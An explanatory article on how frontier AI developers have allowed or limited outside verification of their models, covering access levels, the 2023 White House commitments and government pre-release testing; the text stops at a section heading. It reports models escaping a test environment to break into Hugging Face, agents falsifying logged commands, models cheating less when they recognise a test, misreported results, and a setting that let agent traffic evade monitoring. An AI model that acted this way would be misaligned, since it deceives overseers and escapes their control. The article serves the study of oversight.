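# How frontier AI developers have accepted or resisted external verification of their models

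## What external verification of an AI model involves

External verification of an AI model means that people the developer neither employs nor directs check its claims about the model. Developers claim, for example, that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, that its safeguards hold against determined users, that it follows the principles they have published, and that staff would notice if it misbehaved inside the company. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, have repeatedly promised to let outsiders check such claims. How much outsiders can verify depends mostly on what the developer lets them see.

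OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok, and recent official lists call the company SpaceXAI or SpaceX. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are among the main Chinese developers, and they let anyone download the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers produced by training that make up a model.

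Outside evaluators are fewer and much smaller than the developers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' accounts of the risks. Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by models. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining how models behave. The UK and US governments have their own institutes, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

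### Why a developer's own word is not enough

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, concludes that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it. This is fair, since nobody knows a model better than the company that trained it. But that knowledge is private, and the company has a stake in whether the model is judged safe.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives two reasons for outside assessment. First, developers may not look hard enough for problems, because the teams that correct a model's behaviour work in a hurry and focus mostly on faults that customers would notice. Second, even if developers look carefully, the evidence is in training data and internal records that they cannot publish, so nobody else has reason to believe the result. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it intends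 to carry out such assessments itself, but the second reason holds regardless of anyone's motives.

An accurate statement can also mislead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI said less than 0.1% of its internal traffic was outside its monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run on those tests. The percentage may well have been right, but it gave readers no way to know that the unmonitored traffic included those tests.

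UK AISI considers the science of evaluation too immature for an independent evaluation to certify a model as safe, but it values these evaluations as a separate source of evidence about companies' claims.

### Querying the finished model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the early statement of how access limits an audit. As far as was publicly known, every outside audit of a leading model up to then had used black-box access, in which the auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. The paper's central argument is that black-box tests can show that a failure exists, by finding an input that triggers it, but cannot show that no failure exists, because there are far too many possible inputs to test.

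Suppose a developer announces that its new model does not deceive its users. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines deception as knowingly and covertly pursuing a misaligned goal by causing a false belief in the developer or user, for instance by falsifying experimental results. To check the developer's claim, an evaluator therefore has to find false statements and then determine whether each was a lie or a mistake.

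An evaluator with access only to the finished model can set tasks that create an incentive to lie, such as a programming job with an unreachable target, and compare the model's report with the code it wrote. One clear lie disproves a developer's claim that the model does not lie, but even a thousand honest reports cannot prove it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this level of access is the minimum an informative audit needs, and that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

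That defence weakens if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a trait that researchers call evaluation awareness. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the tester added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On other tasks, Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using numbers slightly different from those in its code, which is close to the behaviour that the imagined developer denies. The work took a couple of days and its author calls it very tentative, but it does show that plain querying can detect test recognition when the tester controls the cue.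 If a model recognises the test in every run without a cue, the tester has no runs without test recognition to compare.

### Removing safeguards and reading the reasoning

Publicly released models have filters and are trained to refuse some requests. When a model refuses, an evaluator cannot tell whether it could have done the task. Developers can therefore give evaluators a "helpful-only" version without the refusal training, or switch off the filters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) favors such versions because they give a better idea of the upper bound on dangerous capabilities. For the deception claim, a helpful-only version shows how well the model could deceive without safety training, but not how often the released model lies to ordinary users.

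A model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, bears more directly on the claim. If the model writes that its result is wrong and then reports success, the evaluator has evidence of intent. The reasoning can also reveal that the model suspects a test, and an evaluator who can edit the reasoning can measure how that suspicion affects the model's actions. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research removed the passages where o3 speculated about being tested, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A claim based on the unedited tests would therefore have understated the problem by nearly half. When the researchers inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

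A model produces its own reasoning text and can recognise a test without mentioning it there, so a transcript that shows no problems is weaker evidence than one that does.

### Weights and training checkpoints

White-box access gives an evaluator the model's weights, or an interface for running their own analyses on them. The evaluator can then read the model's internal activations while it answers, search mathematically for inputs that break it, and train it further to see whether suppressed abilities return. Partial versions, such as seeing the probabilities behind each output word, are called grey-box access.

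An outside evaluator who sees only a model's transcripts can miss most of the cases in which the model is aware of being tested. Apollo Research reports that in Anthropic's own analysis of its Mythos Preview model, the model put this awareness into words in 0.8% of cases, while probes of its internal activations found unspoken awareness in 6.5%.

White-box methods can also provide some evidence that a model lacks a particular behaviour. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. If no classifier can recover a user's politics from the model's internal state, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of sampled answers. An equivalent result for deception would be a serious argument in the developer's favour, although Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect. When a Chinese developer publishes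 a model's weights, anyone can try these methods without permission, but only after release, and the weights don't show how the company trained or used the model.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and release the final one to the public. Pre-deployment testing has mostly covered only that final checkpoint. Apollo Research argues that a model that schemes (covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend) escapes detection in the final checkpoint only if it both chooses well when to scheme and reasons in ways humans cannot follow. Training might produce that combination by accident. For example, if a model reasons openly about fooling its grader halfway through training, the developer might respond by adding examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Later transcripts would then look clean whether or not the model still tended to fool its grader. An evaluator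 with the earlier checkpoint could see the open reasoning that no longer appears in the final one.

How often this happens is unknown. Apollo thinks scheming is much easier to spot mid-training, but calls itself "very uncertain". There is evidence that relevant traits change during a run. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that o3 verbalized awareness of being evaluated 2% of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20% of the time later. Developers can also provide checkpoints fairly easily, through the same kind of interface as a finished model and without handing over weights, and the tests can run alongside training instead of delaying a release. To learn why a trait appeared, the evaluator also needs the training data, the reward signals and a record of what the developer changed when it saw problems.

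### Documents, logs and staff

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to information about how a company built and uses a model. It covers code, training records, internal test results, incident reports and conversations with staff. Without this access, an outsider can test claims about the model but very few claims about the company.

The difference matters because of internal deployment, the developer's use of a model within the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise there, often long before release, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "External deployment is just no longer the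 important barrier for harm." A test of the final checkpoint comes too late for earlier internal use, and a model never meant for the public may get no such test.

Company records and staff interviews can help an outsider check a developer's claim that its model does not deceive users. The developer's own engineers are users too, and logs of their work would show whether the model had reported that tests passed when it had never run them. Incident files would show how managers responded, and staff might describe a habit that nobody wrote down. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) divides a related claim, that a model does not subvert its developers, into four parts: training did not reward subversion, strong tests find no propensity for it, the model never attempted it in internal deployment, and the model's reasoning would reveal it. An outsider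 with access to the finished model can examine the test results and, if the reasoning is visible, some of the last part. Checking the parts about training and internal deployment requires records.

Records can also be incomplete or inaccurate. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had made the recorded commands differ from the real ones, according to Charnock and colleagues. Access to running systems helps verifiers find such gaps. During three weeks inside Anthropic, a METR researcher found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it was no longer monitored, a flaw that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of the company's infrastructure.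 Such findings soon become outdated because the systems keep changing.

Evaluators need time to use any of these kinds of access. In their January taxonomy of access, Charnock and colleagues judge that one to three weeks is usually enough to find only obvious weaknesses, and note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* names Apollo, METR and CAISI as evaluators that lack both the time and the access to run rigorous tests.

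### Why developers limit access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons for not making everything public: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The same concerns apply, less strongly, to sharing information or access with a chosen evaluator. A helpful-only model could assist a real cyberattack. Output probabilities can let a skilled outsider infer a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them.

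Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators too must protect confidential material. Their unpublished test questions lose their value once the developer can prepare for them.

Most of these are reasons to control how an evaluator works, and other industries have long done this with company-owned computers, supervised rooms and confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be the greater leak risk, because rivals regularly try to hire them. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as an algorithm. Even with these precautions, a company can limit the copying of data but has only a visitor's contract to stop them from sharing an idea they remember.

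Developers also fear embarrassment and lawsuits. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order the same for an evaluator's notes. While checks stay voluntary, only the companies that agree to them bear this risk. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept it, because a check that could never find anything embarrassing would reassure nobody.

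### Three questions and three labels

Three questions make one arrangement comparable with another.

- **What could the evaluator see?** The answer includes the version of the model, the records, the staff and the number of days.
- **Who chose and paid the evaluator?** A developer that picks its own examiner can pick a gentle one, and an examiner that depends on one client has reason to keep it.
- **Who controlled publication?** Many contracts give the developer a redaction right, the power to have parts of a report removed before it appears. A right limited to dangerous or secret details is a different thing from a right to remove bad news.

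The questions are based on concerns that evaluators have raised. The most concise statement of these concerns is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices or systems.

Verification can fall short by being hollow, delayed or declined. The label attaches to a particular claim, not to a company, because the same evaluator may have ample access for checking one claim and none for another. (OpenAI likewise wants evaluation reports to specify which claim a test was designed to examine.)

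**Declined** means that the developer refused the access needed to check the claim, or has given none and set no date for it.

**Delayed** means the access was good enough to test the claim but came after the decision it should have informed (usually a public release or the start of internal use) or after a date the developer had promised. A dated promise that the developer has missed but not withdrawn also counts as delayed.

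Access is **hollow** when the developer gave the evaluator too little access or time to have found out if the claim were false. For example, five days of querying a finished model is hollow as a check on the company's internal monitoring. Full access to that monitoring, given two months after the company began using the model internally, is delayed. Access that is both late and inadequate counts as hollow, because an earlier start would not have made it adequate. If an evaluator finds the truth and the developer then removes it from the report, the access was adequate, and the problem falls under who controlled publication.

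## The 2023 White House commitments and how companies kept them

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These were the first major promises about AI that leading developers had made to a government. The companies agreed to let outsiders test their models, but did not specify what the testers would see, who would choose them or who would publish the results.

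### What the companies promised

Four of the eight commitments bear on verification. (The others cover the security of model weights, watermarks for AI-generated images and sound, research on societal risks, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.)

The first commitment, which matters most, was to internal and external red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts by staff and outsiders to make a model behave harmfully. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), the companies said they would develop a testing regime for all major public releases, drawing on "independent domain experts" and giving significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias.

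The second commitment is softer, because the companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also agreed to set up or join a forum on safety standards that could help with this. Under the fourth, they would either offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses, or add their AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes. Under the sixth, they would publish a report on every significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of the adversarial tests that informed its release. They could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if they judged publication irresponsible, and no outsider had a say in that decision.

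The text does not define an independent expert, set a minimum for the experts' time or access, or give them a right to publish. A company can therefore choose and pay its testers and then write the only public account of what they found. The regime is supposed to be "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed", but those words are too vague to show that a particular test fell short.

The numbered commitment on red-teaming does not require companies to test models before release. Pre-release testing appears in the preamble and in the White House's fact sheet for the second round of signatures, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The preamble also lists publishing test results among the companies' duties, without the exception for sensitive findings. Because the red-teaming commitment covers public releases,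 a company does not need an outside test for a model it uses only internally.

### Which models the promises covered

A scope clause narrowed the promises further. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They list OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead sets the threshold at the most advanced model that the signatory itself has produced.

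If Google had released a model in late 2023 that was better than PaLM 2 but not as good as GPT-4, the July wording would not have required outside red-teaming or a public report, because GPT-4 already set the frontier. The September wording would have required both. Neither version would have covered a cheap model slightly weaker than PaLM 2, however many people used it, or a model that was exceptionally good at hacking but weaker overall.

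The September wording is usually broader than the July wording, but it also has a gap. It refers to models a company has produced, while the July examples are models that companies had released. A developer that keeps its strongest model in-house could therefore argue that the September wording doesn't cover a weaker model it releases publicly, even if that model beats everything else on the market. The July wording would cover that release.

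The meaning of "current" is also unclear in both versions. If it refers to the frontier of mid-2023, nearly every later flagship model is in scope. If it refers to a frontier that moves as new models are released, a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to do anything under the July text.

The yardstick probably changed because several of the companies that signed in September were far behind the frontier, and the July wording would have required almost nothing of them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the September wording as a modification of the commitments, but neither the paper nor the September text records whether the first seven companies accepted the change.

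The September version also has more qualifications. Companies need to attend to each listed risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The sections on red-teaming and information sharing both add a phrase about privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. This phrase probably changes little, because it qualifies what companies "understand" about red-teaming and what a forum "can" do, and neither was a firm duty.

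### Who signed

The first seven companies to make the commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). On 12 September 2023, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

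xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. They were not all opposed to making pledges, since xAI and Zhipu both signed the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

### The reviews of 2024

A year after the first companies signed, the news site Transformer reported in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) that companies were keeping the commitments unevenly. Much of its evidence came from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed developers' safety work for the site AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly.

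Bug bounties are the clearest case. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, according to Stein-Perlman. Those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Yet the commitment is worded so loosely that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies", Stein-Perlman wrote. This seems right for any company that took the commitment's second option. It could add its chatbot to an ordinary security programme, pay for reports of leaked passwords, and reject a report that the chatbot had explained how to make a weapon.

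Reaching the right person at a company is also difficult. *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, which checked how outsiders could report model faults, found every company's press contact within minutes. It concluded that companies can make themselves reachable when they have a stronger commercial reason to.

Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly list self-replication. Meta replied that it did assess autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, told Transformer that even when companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know what the companies had tested for or what they had found.

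The companies' own accounts were more positive. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players*, asked the seven original signatories for updates, and all but Inflection gave details. Those six said they ran internal and external tests before release. Anthropic and OpenAI said they worked with the UK and US government institutes. Ben Buchanan, the Biden administration's special adviser on AI, said the companies had kept their promise to publish a report with each major system. That promise is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a report exists. Miller noticed that none of the companies' updates contained the word "audit".

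### Scoring sixteen companies on public evidence

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to find out whether the companies kept their commitments. The researchers turned phrases from the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "External red-teaming" and "Report safety evaluations". Two of them separately scored 16 companies on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and justified each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The team accepted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

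The average score was 53.3%, though the abstracts of the paper's different versions give figures from 52% to 54%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. The table shows the overall scores of the four signatories most relevant here and their scores on the four commitments related to verification.

| | Overall | Red-teaming | Information sharing | Third-party reporting | Public reporting |
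|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 76.7% | 67% | 75% | 50% | 86% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 67% | 75% | 50% | 71% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% | 35% | 53% | 34% | 64% |

Anthropic leads on verification, although OpenAI leads overall. OpenAI's overall lead comes mostly from the commitment to use AI for society's greatest challenges, on which Anthropic scored zero.

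Eight of the 16 companies got the point for external red-teaming: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Amazon and Microsoft did not, although both had told Miller that they ran external tests. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red-teaming that covered every risk area in the commitment. They were also the only two credited with sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US testing institute examine their models.

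Only five companies, including all four in the table, got the point for publishing safety evaluations. Google and Meta got no points for reporting the results of the adversarial tests behind their release decisions. So outsiders could learn that both companies had used external red-teamers but, as Fergusson complained, not enough about what the testing had found.

Eight companies scored zero on third-party reporting. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce no credit, for example, because it did not specify that its bug bounty programme covered its AI systems. OpenAI got full marks, which appears to conflict with Stein-Perlman's account of a bounty that excluded the models. Either OpenAI changed its programme in the second half of 2024 or Wang and colleagues applied a looser standard than Stein-Perlman.

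The security of model weights had the lowest average score, but the headline figures need a correction. They give an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, and count Palantir as a zero, although the paper's table of scores gives it 100%. With that score, the average is 23%, the figure in the paper's results section, and ten companies are at zero. Weight security is still the worst or second-worst area for most signatories outside the top few.

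### What the scores measure

Except in the sixth commitment, the companies never promised to publish proof of compliance, so a company could do everything it agreed to and still score badly. Wang and colleagues accept this but defend their method because the companies made these promises publicly, to a president, and have often spoken in favour of transparency. They also argue that using only the companies' own disclosures is fair, because each company controls its score by deciding what to publish. Companies could probably disclose more without harming their security or profits. Even for weight security, where secrecy has an obvious justification, at least one company had met each indicator.

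This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the scores are too low, but it does much less to address the possibility that they are too high. The researchers required "publicly verifiable" evidence, but for a red-teaming exercise that evidence is usually the company's own description, and hardly anyone can verify the exercise itself. A company that describes a test well gets the point whether the outside experts had an afternoon or three months, and whether or not they found the result alarming. The researchers themselves complain that companies' statements about the commitments are often high-level and come without proof. They also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it.

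The scores are therefore best read as a measure of disclosure, and they are more informative for some promises than others. A zero for bug bounties is strong evidence of a broken promise, because a bounty program cannot attract reports from outsiders who don't know it exists. A zero for external red-teaming is weaker evidence, although a company that had hired respected testers would have good reason to say so. A zero for weight security may only mean that the company keeps its security measures private.

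Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, whether or not that model was powerful enough to fall under the commitments' scope clause. A company could therefore score poorly without having broken a commitment.

The four watermarking indicators also somewhat inflate the overall average. Companies scored 92% on these indicators, in many cases because they made no image or audio models and so had nothing to watermark. Without them, the average for all companies falls to about 47%.

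This evidence does not show that the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. To distinguish the commitments' effects from existing practice, they recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they have done for each commitment. Nobody asked for such a report in 2023, and the White House set up no mechanism to monitor compliance.

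The findings fit with an earlier one-year review in MIT Technology Review, for which the journalist Melissa Heikkilä questioned the first seven companies. Heikkilä found that they had taken steps on red-teaming and watermarking but had done less on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting.

### Whether the commitments still have force

The commitments never had legal force and carried no penalties. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, so the commitments did not formally end with the Biden administration. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the companies' promises.

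Some signatories continued to affirm the commitments. In a statement that the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, published in February 2025, Amazon said it was still investing in safety in line with them, including through red-teaming. Anthropic's position was less clear. It had kept a web page matching its voluntary commitments to its actions, which Wang and colleagues cited as a model for other developers. In early 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the 2023 commitments had disappeared from the page. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal was not a change in substance and that "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments", as People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

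Clark also said that the company was working on a fix. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's commitments page, the entries on risk assessment, information sharing and public reporting cite the G7's code of conduct and the Seoul commitments, but not the 2023 White House commitments. The page still lists the practices, including external red-teaming and work with government institutes. Anthropic seems to have stopped treating the 2023 text as the reason for these practices, though it may still consider itself bound by that text.

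A company could also argue that regulation has already ended the commitments under their own terms. Anthropic, for example, publishes a separate framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. It is unclear whether a state law can end a promise made to the federal government, because the text doesn't specify whose regulations count or who decides. In 2023 the White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, while GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* left open whether they would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

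The federal government has since moved on to new voluntary arrangements. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed to a framework that lets the government review frontier models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Baffling* (2026), and only the companies that might take part would know the details. Outsiders therefore could not score the companies against it in the way Wang and colleagues scored them against the 2023 commitments.

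## Access for government testing institutes before release

The White House commitments let companies choose their own outside testers. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British government proposed testing by the state, which companies would neither choose nor pay. The UK launched an AI Safety Institute to do this, and the US government founded one too. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the British institute as the first state-backed body for evaluating advanced models and reports that seven more countries followed within two years.

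### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The written record is a short statement by the summit's chair, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists the participants in a session on 2 November: ten countries, the European Union, and leaders from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks a day earlier, but the list includes neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese developer.

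According to the statement, the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. Tests for dangerous capabilities should take place both before and after release. The statement makes each government responsible for ensuring that models developed in its country are externally evaluated, while developers are responsible for their own safety testing. It does not require companies to give anyone a model, and it does not specify which version testers should receive or for how many days.

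The home-country wording matters because most of the companies present were American. It gave Britain a claim on Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but only a weak one on OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Governments would cooperate "as appropriate", and another clause preserved the responsibilities of countries where people use a model.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, described the outcome much more strongly. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the UK's existing privileged access to their models. The UK government kept closer to the statement in its press release, saying that governments had a role in seeing that external testing occurred, so responsibility for safety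 would no longer rest solely with the companies.

The written statement doesn't support the speech's suggestion that the British institute would receive the next GPT or Claude before the public did.

### The Politico report of April 2024

Five months later, Politico reported that three of the four major developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised the findings in its newsletter and named the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with only Google DeepMind having shared models in advance. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the Center called the most powerful language model then available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it.

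Anthropic's Jack Clark did not deny this, telling Politico that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should only have to follow American rules. People at other laboratories worried that testing could leak trade secrets or slow releases.

Meta's reply fits the Bletchley statement's wording about home countries quite well. It is a less convincing reason to refuse all cooperation, because the US and UK governments had already agreed to work together on testing.

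The Center for AI Safety took the episode as a strong sign that companies would not keep safety promises that conflicted with their business interests. Others doubted that the companies had made such a promise. In *RobertM's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM traced the supposed commitment back to the chair's statement and found no pledge by any company to submit its models. RobertM also pointed out that Sunak might have had an incentive to overstate the summit's success.

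There are two good replies to this. First, one participant in the discussion remembered many people in AI policy, including staff of the institute, saying that the companies had made such commitments. Second, the companies did not dispute that they had agreed to something when journalists asked them. RobertM thought they might have kept quiet to avoid embarrassing a prime minister. That is possible, but they would still bear some responsibility for letting a government believe in a promise for five months.

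The most likely explanation is an informal understanding whose details nobody settled. A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter similarly thought that the companies had probably violated the spirit of a handshake agreement but no specific written commitment. The newsletter's opening paragraph was later changed to describe the evidence more carefully.

Even Politico's factual finding is hard to confirm. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion reported hearing privately, from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the article was badly wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models. This is anonymous hearsay and deserves little weight. The reason given for not saying more was that information about unreleased models is secret. That secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether a company has kept such a promise.

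If Politico was right, Anthropic declined a government check of Claude 3 before release. Google DeepMind had a better record, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving the British institute access.

### Written agreements and the first joint tests

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made the first agreements with named companies. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release and suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

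OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute were far more definite than anything in the Bletchley statement, since each company agreed to provide access to its own models. But Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The announcement did not define a major model, set a minimum time for testing or promise that the public would see the results.

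The two institutes released a joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one on OpenAI's o1 in December. They tested Claude's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. Both institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The published jailbreak result is the best evidence from this period that a government institute could test a model before release and then publish findings unflattering to its developer.

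Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, but their testing agreements continued. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became CAISI in June.

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. xAI had taken part in the session at Bletchley two and a half years earlier. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Neither NIST announcement names Meta, though Meta joined the federal review framework of August 2026.

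The May announcement is the clearest account of what the American testers see. Developers "frequently" give them models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. (It has also tested Chinese open-weight models.)

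### How GPT-5.6 needed clearance

Until mid-2026, a developer that disliked a government test could release its model anyway. An executive order that June kept the arrangement formally voluntary. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to trusted partners. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply. The order also specified that this part of it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

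The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that same month closely resembled preclearance. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. On 26 June it released the model to only about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve individual customers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already faced similar restrictions.

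OpenAI gave a milder account in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It described the limited preview as a response to a government request and wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which is not quite the same as needing approval. It also argued that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

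The Commerce Department cleared a wide release less than two weeks later. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reported that the clearance followed more testing by CAISI and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer the centre's questions.

OpenAI objected publicly but complied, under an order that gave the government no power to license models. It is unclear whether the company could have refused in practice, but no private evaluator has had comparable influence over a release.

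The episode was less useful to anyone outside the government who wanted to check OpenAI's claims. OpenAI had announced that the model could find bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. CAISI was well placed to test that claim, and its clearance suggests that it found nothing alarming enough to keep the restrictions in place. But the clearance alone doesn't show whether officials confirmed OpenAI's claim or found the model more dangerous than OpenAI described and judged the safeguards sufficient.

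The voluntary federal framework that followed in August was no easier to inspect, because it was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a way to test advanced models' hacking abilities.

### Britain's place in the queue

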